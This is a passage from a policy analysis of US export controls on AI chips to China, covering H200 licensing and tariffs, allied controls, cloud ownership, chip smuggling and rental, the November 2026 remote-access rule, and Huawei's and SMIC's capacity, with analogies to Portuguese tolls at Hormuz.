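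In July the administration reversed the decision after lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In August BIS approved sales on the understanding that the government would receive 15% of the proceeds. The bureau never published a rule explaining the legal basis, even though the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for considering a licence.

China then rejected the chips. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had said on television that the plan was to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told companies not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips. Chinese officials also said the H20 might be a security risk. Nvidia sold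 only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, a 15% share of which would have been $7.5 million.

### A quarter of the H200

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with more than six times the H20's TPP. This time the administration published its rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000. The bureau said the change was needed to preserve American leadership in AI.

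To export H200s to China, Nvidia had to certify that doing so would not delay any American order. It could send China no more than half as many as it had shipped to American users. Chinese buyers had to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test a sample of every batch.

The testing also allowed the United States to tax the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips had to enter the United States on their way to China, and a proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25% tariff on them when they arrived. Portugal similarly made Asian captains call at its ports so that it could collect duty before they sailed on.

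The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines three objections to this arrangement. The tariff relies on a 1962 law that lets the president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security, but the tariff seems intended to charge for exports. It may also amount to a forbidden licence fee. It may also be an unconstitutional export tax, since the chips would not enter the country if the licence rule didn't require it.

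Defenders can reply that the government collects the money on imports, that the tariff might also apply to some chips for use in the United States, and that Nvidia could avoid it by making the chips there. The first point is true, but the second is weak because the proclamation exempts nearly every domestic use. Courts may never settle the matter. Nvidia is the obvious plaintiff, but if it won, the government could refuse its export licences. Two shareholders went to court in Delaware, but they asked only to see company records.

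#### Did China take them?

In late February 2026, Bloomberg Government reported that, according to the top US export enforcer, Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China (*Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, another American official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). The first real deliveries came in August, under import licences that China had introduced. James reported that American licences allowed each buyer up to about 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside the Chinese mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

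Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

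The estimate of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, they would be worth $12 billion, five times its licensed sales to China in that quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the estimate may be too high. Either way, Beijing kept out far more chips than it let in, while Chinese companies were short of computing power.

### What allies add and what they lose

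American controls on chipmaking machines would achieve little if other countries sold China the same machines. Suppose American companies supply half of China's machines of some type, Japanese and Dutch companies supply 45%, and Chinese companies supply the remaining 5%. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 in the earlier formula, losing the American machines doubles China's costs, and losing the Japanese and Dutch machines as well raises them to twenty times their original level. Nobody knows the true elasticity for these machines, but the allies' contribution is clearly much larger than their market share suggests. If the allies did not take part, American companies would also lose sales to foreign competitors.

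Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023, after talks with Washington. ASML already couldn't send its EUV machines to China, and the Dutch controls also restricted some of its older deep-ultraviolet machines. In December 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security created new direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls. A government that cooperates therefore keeps the right to make licensing decisions for its companies that Washington might otherwise make.

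ASML's losses are hard to measure. China provided 36% of its sales in 2024, more than before the Dutch controls, because Chinese chipmakers were buying as many of the permitted machines as they could. ASML would presumably have sold EUV machines there too if it had been allowed to. Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025) describes Europe as choosing between access to a fast-growing market and alignment with the United States. It reports an argument that looser rules would help ASML hold off Chinese competitors, which don't have to compete with ASML in China for sales of the machines it can't sell there.

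Taiwan gave up the Huawei orders, though other customers soon took up the freed capacity at TSMC. In June 2025 it also put Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC on its own control list. The listing matters because Taiwan, unlike the United States, can send inspectors and prosecutors to a Taiwanese company.

South Korea is more exposed, because Samsung and SK Hynix have large memory factories in China that need new equipment. The United States used to let them bring it in without individual licences. From the end of 2025 it replaced that privilege with one-year permission, so the companies can keep the factories running but have to ask Washington every year. Since December 2024 American rules have also stopped them from selling high-bandwidth memory to China.

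The State Department launched a wider grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025. Japan and South Korea signed its declaration, while the Netherlands and Taiwan took part in the first meeting without signing. Members pledge to cooperate on supplies of minerals, energy, chips and data centres, to reduce excessive dependence on any one source, and to keep sensitive technology away from "countries of concern". The declaration is not a treaty, and it doesn't oblige any member to refuse a particular sale. The United States still relies on separate agreements with each government and on the direct product rule to block specific sales.

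The H200 sales made these agreements harder to defend. Allies were giving up business with China for the sake of security, while Nvidia sold China a powerful chip and the US government took a quarter of the price. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's changes of policy make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Allies have little reason to turn away customers if they expect Washington to relax its controls within a year.

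### Deny, sell or bargain

People who want to deny China advanced chips argue that its AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, and that each year of delay preserves an American lead. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative research group, says the White House's own plan of July 2025 called for denying chips to adversaries and pressing allies not to fill the gap. He regards the H20 and H200 decisions as departures from that plan. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of protecting loopholes for China while claiming to want to win.

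Chatham House doubts that chips are a lasting chokepoint, because smugglers get round the controls and developers keep finding ways to do more with less computing power. Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released highly competitive models despite the controls. *Great Power Antinomies* argues from the same case that either DeepSeek had no advanced American chips, and so didn't need them, or it had them, and the ban had failed.

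According to the Congressional Research Service, DeepSeek used the H800, a chip that Nvidia sold legally until October 2023. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that the 2022 limits had a gap than evidence that chips don't matter. Better methods also help companies with many chips, so they don't by themselves close the distance between the United States and China. Chatham House accepts that the controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese companies.

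The argument for selling is that if Chinese developers can buy good American chips, they will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will have fewer customers to pay for its next design. The pepper holder had the same reason for charging 10 instead of 30. Huang also objected to losing the business. In an interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), he called giving up the market "a disservice to our country".

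But the low toll keeps rivals away only if buyers trust it to last. In 2025 the United States allowed H20 sales to China, stopped them and allowed them again within about four months, so no Chinese company could safely plan a data centre around the chip. Buyers also learned from Lutnick's remark that the sales were meant to make them dependent. China had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips since at least 2014, so more tact might not have changed its mind. It could also buy American chips while it built up its own industry.

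The administration has also used controls as leverage in negotiations. In July 2025 it lifted a new licence requirement on chip-design software after China agreed to resume exports of rare-earth magnets, which the United States needed. That November, as part of a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended the Entity List to companies owned by those already on it.

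Some former officials object that the United States had always refused to trade security controls for commercial concessions. Once it makes such trades, China has a reason to threaten to restrict supplies whenever it wants a control removed, and every new control looks like the start of a negotiation.

The three aims conflict. Denial and selling both work best if everyone expects the policy to last, but bargaining requires a government that will change its policy if offered enough in return. The United States pursued all three aims between 2025 and 2026, and its frequent changes of policy probably did more damage than any consistent choice among them would have.

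### Hormuz and the 25% share

Portugal and the United States each controlled a chokepoint, let a rival have the goods, and took a share of their value. Portugal taxed spices passing through Hormuz rather than trying to close the strait to them. The United States at first refused China its best chips, then licensed sales of one of them in return for a quarter of the price.

Unlike the Portuguese government in Asia, the American government didn't need the revenue from its tariff. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise $600 million, if customs officers valued the chips at their sale price. The federal government spends that much in about 45 minutes, at roughly $7 trillion a year. In 2025 Huang put the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. Even if Nvidia captured all of it, the tariff would raise $12.5 billion a year, less than 0.2% of federal spending.

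Sales of $50 billion a year would be about a tenth of Nvidia's current total. The pressure to allow exports therefore came mostly from Nvidia rather than from the government's interest in revenue. In this, Nvidia was closer to the private traders of Portuguese Asia, who profited from shipments their government had forbidden, although Nvidia got the rules changed and sold its chips legally. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

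Pepper and chips also did different kinds of harm. Pepper that passed Hormuz competed with the king's own pepper, so his loss was commercial, and he could in principle have compared it with the customs revenue. An H200 sold in China takes a sale from Chinese chipmakers, which suits the United States, but Chinese AI companies, and perhaps the Chinese army, then use it for years. Nobody can put a dollar value on that harm, so nobody can say whether 25% is enough to compensate for it.

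Merchants at Hormuz paid the duty because they wanted their spices to reach Aleppo. Chinese internet companies wanted Nvidia's H200 chips, but their government decided how many they could have, and in 2026 it withheld most of the chips. When Nvidia stopped shipping them in November, the United States lost a toll that had raised significant revenue for only a few months.

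## Cloud capacity, rented access and smuggled chips

An export licence specifies who may receive a chip, but the recipient can then rent it to someone else over a network. Control of computing power therefore also depends on the companies that own data centres.

### Who owns the machines

Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm Synergy cited in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Haranas's comparison of company earnings puts Amazon's cloud revenue at $46 billion, or about 27% of the total. Amazon's share had fallen by three percentage points in a year, while Google's had risen by three. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held 67% of the market in the second quarter, according to Haranas.

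Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of 1,410 for the cloud market, about the same as for a market of seven equal firms. Markets above 1,800 count as highly concentrated, so the cloud is fairly competitive by this measure.

The cloud market also includes websites, file storage and other services that don't need accelerators. For AI compute alone, the research group Epoch AI estimates who has acquired accelerators, measured by the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Five American companies owned 71% of the total it could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

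| Owner | AI compute at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 13% |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11% |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% |
| Everyone else | About 6 | 29% |

These numbers are rough. Most of Google's compute comes from its own TPU chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents. Some of the 20 million sold were not yet installed in a data centre, and Epoch AI assumes that about 16 million were running.

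The five companies' shares give an HHI of about 1,240, plus a little for the small owners, so AI compute looks no more concentrated than the cloud as a whole. But grouping the shares by the owners' home country raises the index to at least 5,041, the contribution of the American 71% alone. A customer who dislikes Amazon's prices can move to Google, but moving gives no protection from the American government, because both companies have to obey American law, even in their data centres in Ireland or Singapore. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order them to hand over data stored abroad.

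OpenAI and Anthropic also rent hardware from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and own very little of what they use, according to Epoch AI.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that in 2027 the United States will have 6 to 12 times as much compute as Chinese companies can use, depending largely on how strictly Washington enforces its controls.

### Cutting off a tenant

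A company that rents accelerators needs continuous access to them, and the cloud provider that owns them can close its account within minutes from another country. Customs officers at Hormuz, by contrast, had no power over a merchant once he had passed. The provider also knows how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and who pays. But it usually doesn't look at what its customers compute, and it may not know who is behind the company that pays.

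In July 2025 Microsoft cut the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy off from its own email and documents, a few days after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara, which is partly Russian-owned. India had not joined the sanctions. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the service about a week after cutting it off.

That September, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military intelligence unit. *The Guardian* had reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon, so Microsoft's refusal may have achieved little.

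The facts of a third case are disputed. The United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in February 2025, and in May the Associated Press reported that he had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product.

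None of these customers was training a large AI model. An AI developer would probably find it harder to switch cloud companies, because accelerators are scarce and another company might have none free for months.

#### What worried governments are building

Several governments now want computing power that no foreign company can switch off. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion plan for four or five AI "gigafactories", with about 100,000 advanced chips in each. Germany started up Jupiter, a public supercomputer with some 24,000 Nvidia chips. India gives start-ups and researchers subsidised use of more than 30,000 accelerators. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany, run by EU residents, though its parent company is American.

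Most of these projects also run on American chips, so they can bypass the cloud companies but still depend on Nvidia, TSMC and US export licences.

Owning chips still gives a country more time to respond to a cutoff than renting them does. Suppose a country uses 100,000 accelerators and needs to replace a fifth of them each year. If it rents them all from an American company that cuts it off, it loses access to all of them immediately. If it owns them and the United States stops selling it new ones, it still has 80,000 after a year and 60,000 after two. The remaining chips will fall behind newer models and spare parts may run short, but the government can use the time to negotiate or find another supplier.

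### Smuggled chips

Chinese buyers began looking for ways around the American controls as soon as they took effect in October 2022. Most of the known methods are old. A company in a third country buys the chips openly and resells them, or someone lies about what a shipment contains or where it is going.

The Center for a New American Security, a research group in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the center worked mainly from reported cases. The range is wide because it had to judge how many other cases had gone unreported.

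The *Financial Times* instead used sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and concluded that Chinese sellers had handled at least $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. If these were all B200s at about $60,000 each, a common price in China at the time, that would be about 17,000 chips in a quarter, or 67,000 a year. A B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100s that smugglers mostly carried in 2024, so the two estimates imply similar amounts of computing power.

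Prosecutions provide a third check:

- In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone to Malaysia. Its government later put the value of the servers at about $390 million.
- In Texas, a company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.
- In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China. The case concerns sales of about $2.5 billion to a company in South-East Asia.
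- American agents also arrested the owner of a technology reseller over an alleged $300 million scheme, according to a headline in Martin (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*.

The three American cases involve just under $3 billion of equipment. At $30,000 a chip, that is at most 99,000 chips over roughly two years. The actual number is lower, because servers contain other expensive parts and some of the servers never reached China. Prosecutors have also yet to prove the charges in two of the cases. But investigators rarely find most of what smugglers carry, so a true total of 100,000 or more chips a year is plausible.

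BIS, which enforces the controls, had fewer than 600 employees in 2024 to cover all controlled exports, from chips to aircraft parts. In 2025 it had a single export control officer for South-East Asia. Even if that officer had inspected a different data centre every working day, it might have taken a year to return to the same chip.

### Renting abroad

A Chinese company could use controlled chips without smuggling them by renting access to chips outside China. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security decided that providing computing capacity over a network was a service, not an export. The bureau confirmed this in 2014.

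Under a rule added in 2023, a Chinese company couldn't buy 1,000 H100s for a subsidiary in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them all to the Chinese company.

Exporters became unsure whether even the 2023 requirement still applied, because the Diffusion Rule, which the government had decided not to enforce, had moved part of it to another section of the regulations. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS said that the 2023 requirement had applied throughout. It also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

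The boundary between buying and renting was open to argument as well. If a Malaysian company bought chips for a single Chinese customer that paid in advance and used all of their computing time, a prosecutor could argue that the chips were really for the customer, while the company could point to the 2009 opinion. In May 2025 the bureau had also warned that operators might need a licence if they knew a Chinese customer would train AI models for weapons or military intelligence.

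#### How much they rented

There is no public total for the chips Chinese companies rent abroad, but some deals were large. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that the Shanghai company INF Tech had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Jakarta. A month later, the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, had access to most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese company, Datasection. If the chips are as fast as the B200, the two deals together are equivalent to as many as 39,000 H100s, more than a quarter of the median estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024.

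Rhodium's model projects that the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 would rise from 6 to 12 if the United States blocked remote access and smuggling and withdrew its licences for H200 sales. If American compute stays the same, those three sources would supply about half of the compute Chinese companies would have without these restrictions. The model doesn't show how much of that half comes from renting.

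### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, rented out compute for training AI models and was one of Nvidia's biggest chip customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the two companies.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site the next month, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that Justice was now leading a criminal investigation. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026).

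On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, and it will normally refuse licences to supply them. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. BIS does not say in the notice that any diversion took place.

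Whether anyone broke the law depends on facts that investigators have not published. If Megaspeed sent chips into China without a licence, it broke the rules of 2022. If it kept them in South-East Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, the 2009 opinion probably protected it. If its headquarters or ultimate parent was really in China, suppliers needed a licence to sell it advanced chips, wherever the chips ended up. Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese games company called 7Road, and the notice lists "7Road International" as another name for the Singaporean and Thai companies.

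The listing came about two years after the government's first inquiry. Rhodium mentions reports that the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, and that a proposed listing, which the Treasury secretary wanted, then stalled for months. If these reports are accurate, the United States had much the same problem as Portugal, whose officials at Hormuz had their own reasons to let goods through.

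Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's president, chief executive and director on 12 November, NVIDIA announced, and the board is looking for a permanent successor.

The listing stops Megaspeed from buying more. It doesn't remove the chips that Megaspeed already has.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

Four days before the listing, a new rule narrowed the 2009 opinion. According to the BIS announcement (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

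The rule controls chips according to what their owner will do with them, and still doesn't treat an hour of computing as an export. Morrison Foerster explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from Macau or any country under an American arms embargo, including China. As in the earlier rules, a Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

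"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 (1,978 trillion 8-bit operations a second, multiplied by 8), so the limit is 758 H100s.

| Nvidia chip | TPP of one chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | About 36,000 | 333 |

Both of the large rental deals reported in 2025 would be far over the limit. The 2,300 chips in Jakarta have a combined TPP of about 83 million, seven times what the rule allows without a licence.

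But 758 H100s are still enough to train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. A customer with 758 H100s could do the same work in about five months. The leading models of 2026 need far more compute than V3, so the limit is a much greater obstacle to matching them than to training a model like V3.

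Several provisions are there to stop operators from arranging their business around the limit:

- Data centres that share work over a network as a single system count as one.
- If an owner buys chips for one purpose and later gives Chinese customers more than the limit, that change also needs a licence.
- An exporter can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign product in which they are only a small part of the value.
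- Data centres that already provided more than the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

There is also an exception for commercial recommender systems, which suggest videos or products to users.

#### Five more countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. Johnson reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries.

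Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company can qualify for an exemption if the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft could bring chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor would have to apply for one. The exemption makes sense for enforcement, since the US government can punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. It also pushes business towards the companies that already own most of the world's AI compute, and gives the five governments a reason to want another supplier.

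Singapore has so far chosen to cooperate. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the country could help American officials check how buyers use AI chips and would not let anyone get around the controls, according to a headline in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures.

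### TSMC turns orders away

Chinese companies could also design their own accelerators and have a foreign foundry make them. In 2024 analysts who took apart a Huawei accelerator found a processor made by TSMC. TSMC had apparently made it for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which it stopped supplying. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025 and mentioned a risk of diversion to Huawei in its notice (Federal Register, 2025).

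That month the bureau also told foundries to presume that advanced processors were data-centre chips subject to American export controls unless someone could show otherwise. For some Chinese customers, TSMC could rebut that presumption by checking the design's computing power and other features. The November rule removed that option, so TSMC must now treat these customers' advanced chips as controlled and seek an American licence unless an exception applies.

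A Reuters report in *The Straits Times* cites two people familiar with TSMC's response as saying that the company halted affected orders on its 16-nanometre and more advanced production lines unless the customer obtained a licence. These customers can generally still use the older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but not with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips are made on 7-nanometre or more advanced lines. Samsung also suspended some shipments, according to the *Financial Times*.

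TSMC also began to check more closely where its customers operate, who their parent companies and main shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips travel. The checks cover orders through subsidiaries and intermediaries in places including Taiwan, Europe and the United States.

A source told Reuters that some Chinese designers were still getting 7-nanometre AI chips from TSMC until 19 November, but Reuters could not establish under what arrangements. If the source is right, this supply continued for four years after the United States first limited China's access to advanced chips.

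This part of the rule should be easier to enforce than the part about data centres. Only a few companies can make such chips, each order takes months, and a foundry such as TSMC has the complete design before it starts production, even if the customer hides who owns it.

### Objections and doubts

The rule took effect on the day it was published, without the usual comment period first, and companies have until 19 January 2027 to respond. Some may repeat the American chip industry's complaints about the Diffusion Rule. The trade association SIA (2025) called that rule "poorly calibrated" and objected that it covered mainstream products regardless of use or quantity. The new limit of 12,000,000 TPP partly meets that objection by exempting small users, but the licences for the five countries have no such minimum for ordinary buyers.

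Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the limit and over when two data centres are "linked". An operator with sites in several countries may have to keep its Chinese customers on separate machines, which is wasteful because much of the cloud's advantage comes from customers sharing machines.

The law firm also calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals contestable. Operators who relied on the 2009 opinion may now learn that the government considers some of what they did unlawful.

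Enforcement will be difficult. An exporter needs a licence for this use only if it has "knowledge" of it. That includes cases where the exporter chose to ignore warning signs, but a well-hidden owner may leave none. The limit also applies separately to each data centre or linked group, so a company could still assemble a good deal of compute by renting a permitted amount from each of several unconnected operators. Training one very large model that way is hard because the chips need fast connections, but the work of answering users' questions is much easier to divide.

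The American government also can't send agents into a foreign data centre without the host country's permission, and it depends on the operator's records to learn who uses which chip. Its main threat is to block future chip shipments, which should work on a company that plans to expand and has no good alternative to Nvidia. The threat matters much less to an operator that already has all the chips it wants, or that was set up for one deal.

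### Pepper ships and data centres

AI accelerators are at first much easier to track than spices were. A Portuguese captain cruising off Aden had to find ships at sea, and pepper from one port looked like pepper from any other. Nearly all the best accelerators come from one foundry, a few companies design them, and each has a serial number. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town and is visible in satellite images. In December 2025 Nvidia also announced optional software that can help operators confirm where their chips are.

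Servers become harder to trace after the first sale. A server can pass through several companies, each in a different country, and its destination can be falsely declared, much as Portuguese officers at Hormuz issued passes for one port to ships bound for another. Portugal could board ships without permission, but an American inspector in Malaysia needs the Malaysian government's consent, and the servers may be gone by the time it arrives.

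When a company in Shanghai rents chips in a Jakarta data centre, only data crosses the border, not cargo, and customs officers cannot tell from the traffic which model the chips are training. The data centre's operator can log every chip and hour used, a record more detailed than a harbour master's, but the account may be in the name of a shell company.

By the end of the sixteenth century, the Red Sea may have carried more pepper than Portugal took to Lisbon, whereas the median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 is less than 1% of the 20 million H100 equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. A seller who wanted only to keep prices high could ignore a leak that small, but a government trying to deny a rival the use of advanced chips can't, because chips last for years and a few thousand can train a competitive model. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and 140,000 would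 equip 68 clusters of that size.

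## China's own chips and its control of minerals

Besides smuggling chips and renting them abroad, China can respond to American controls by making its own chips or by withholding something the United States needs. It has long been trying to make its own, and since 2023 it has repeatedly withheld minerals whose supply it controls.

### Huawei's accelerators

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, began mass-producing its Ascend 950 accelerator in early 2026. Epoch AI compared Huawei with Nvidia, using published specifications and its own estimates of output and prices.

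| 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Chip compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| 4-bit operations a second | 2 quadrillion | 13.5 quadrillion |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 4 | 8 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Total output in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much less powerful, so their total computing power is under 4% of that of Nvidia's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations also estimated 4% for 2026, using what it considered very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production, and expected 2% in 2027. Figures cited by Feith imply 1 to 2%.

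The Ascend compares better when running a finished model. To answer a user, a chip has to read the model's data from memory repeatedly, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. At the prices in the table, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei also plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system, while Nvidia connects 72 in a rack. But distant chips in Huawei's system have to share connections, and Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how much this slows them.

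Software is a bigger problem for training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers helping on site, couldn't complete a run, and went back to Nvidia. The think tank CEIAS finds that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training. Running models on Huawei's chips is easier. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026) reports that free software now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems.

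### SMIC's yields and CXMT's memory

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes most of Huawei's new processors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase its density by only about 20%.

SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. Defects fall roughly at random, so a large chip is more likely to contain one. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 26% of 665-square-millimetre chips would have no defects, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre chips. Huawei reduced the size of its processors by about that much between its 2025 accelerator and the Ascend 950, probably because it could no longer rely on processors from TSMC. The Decoder reports that Huawei had stockpiled over 2.9 million TSMC processors despite the export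 controls.

An Ascend accelerator takes about eight months to make from a blank wafer, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware, while TSMC needs about three months for similar chips. The delay also slows learning, because engineers who change an early step wait much longer to see the result.

Even so, memory limits Huawei more than processors do. In 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of them to make millions of Ascend processors a month. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Of the year's 1.5 million Ascends, only about 240,000 contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind, and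 the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks.

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, but Huawei could remain far behind Nvidia even if the expansion succeeds, because Nvidia's chips are improving too. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei, and gets 2.7 times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Together, these advantages give Nvidia almost 200 times the computing power Huawei can get from accelerators that use only Chinese memory. By 2028 the memory gap should fall to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9 times, so Nvidia would still have about 100 times as much computing power.

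### Why a lithography machine is harder to move than a nutmeg tree

SMIC made its best-known chips on ASML machines. According to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, China made its 7-nanometre chips with deep-ultraviolet machines that it had stockpiled before export restrictions took effect. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in October 2025 that foreign companies were still selling China large quantities of very capable equipment less advanced than extreme-ultraviolet machines.

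China began producing its own advanced DUV machines in 2026 (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) relays a report that the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong would receive the first ones that year. It adds that a month earlier the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, had expected commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. The forecast may still be right about scale. China planned to make five machines in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *Inclusive governance takes center stage*, while James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

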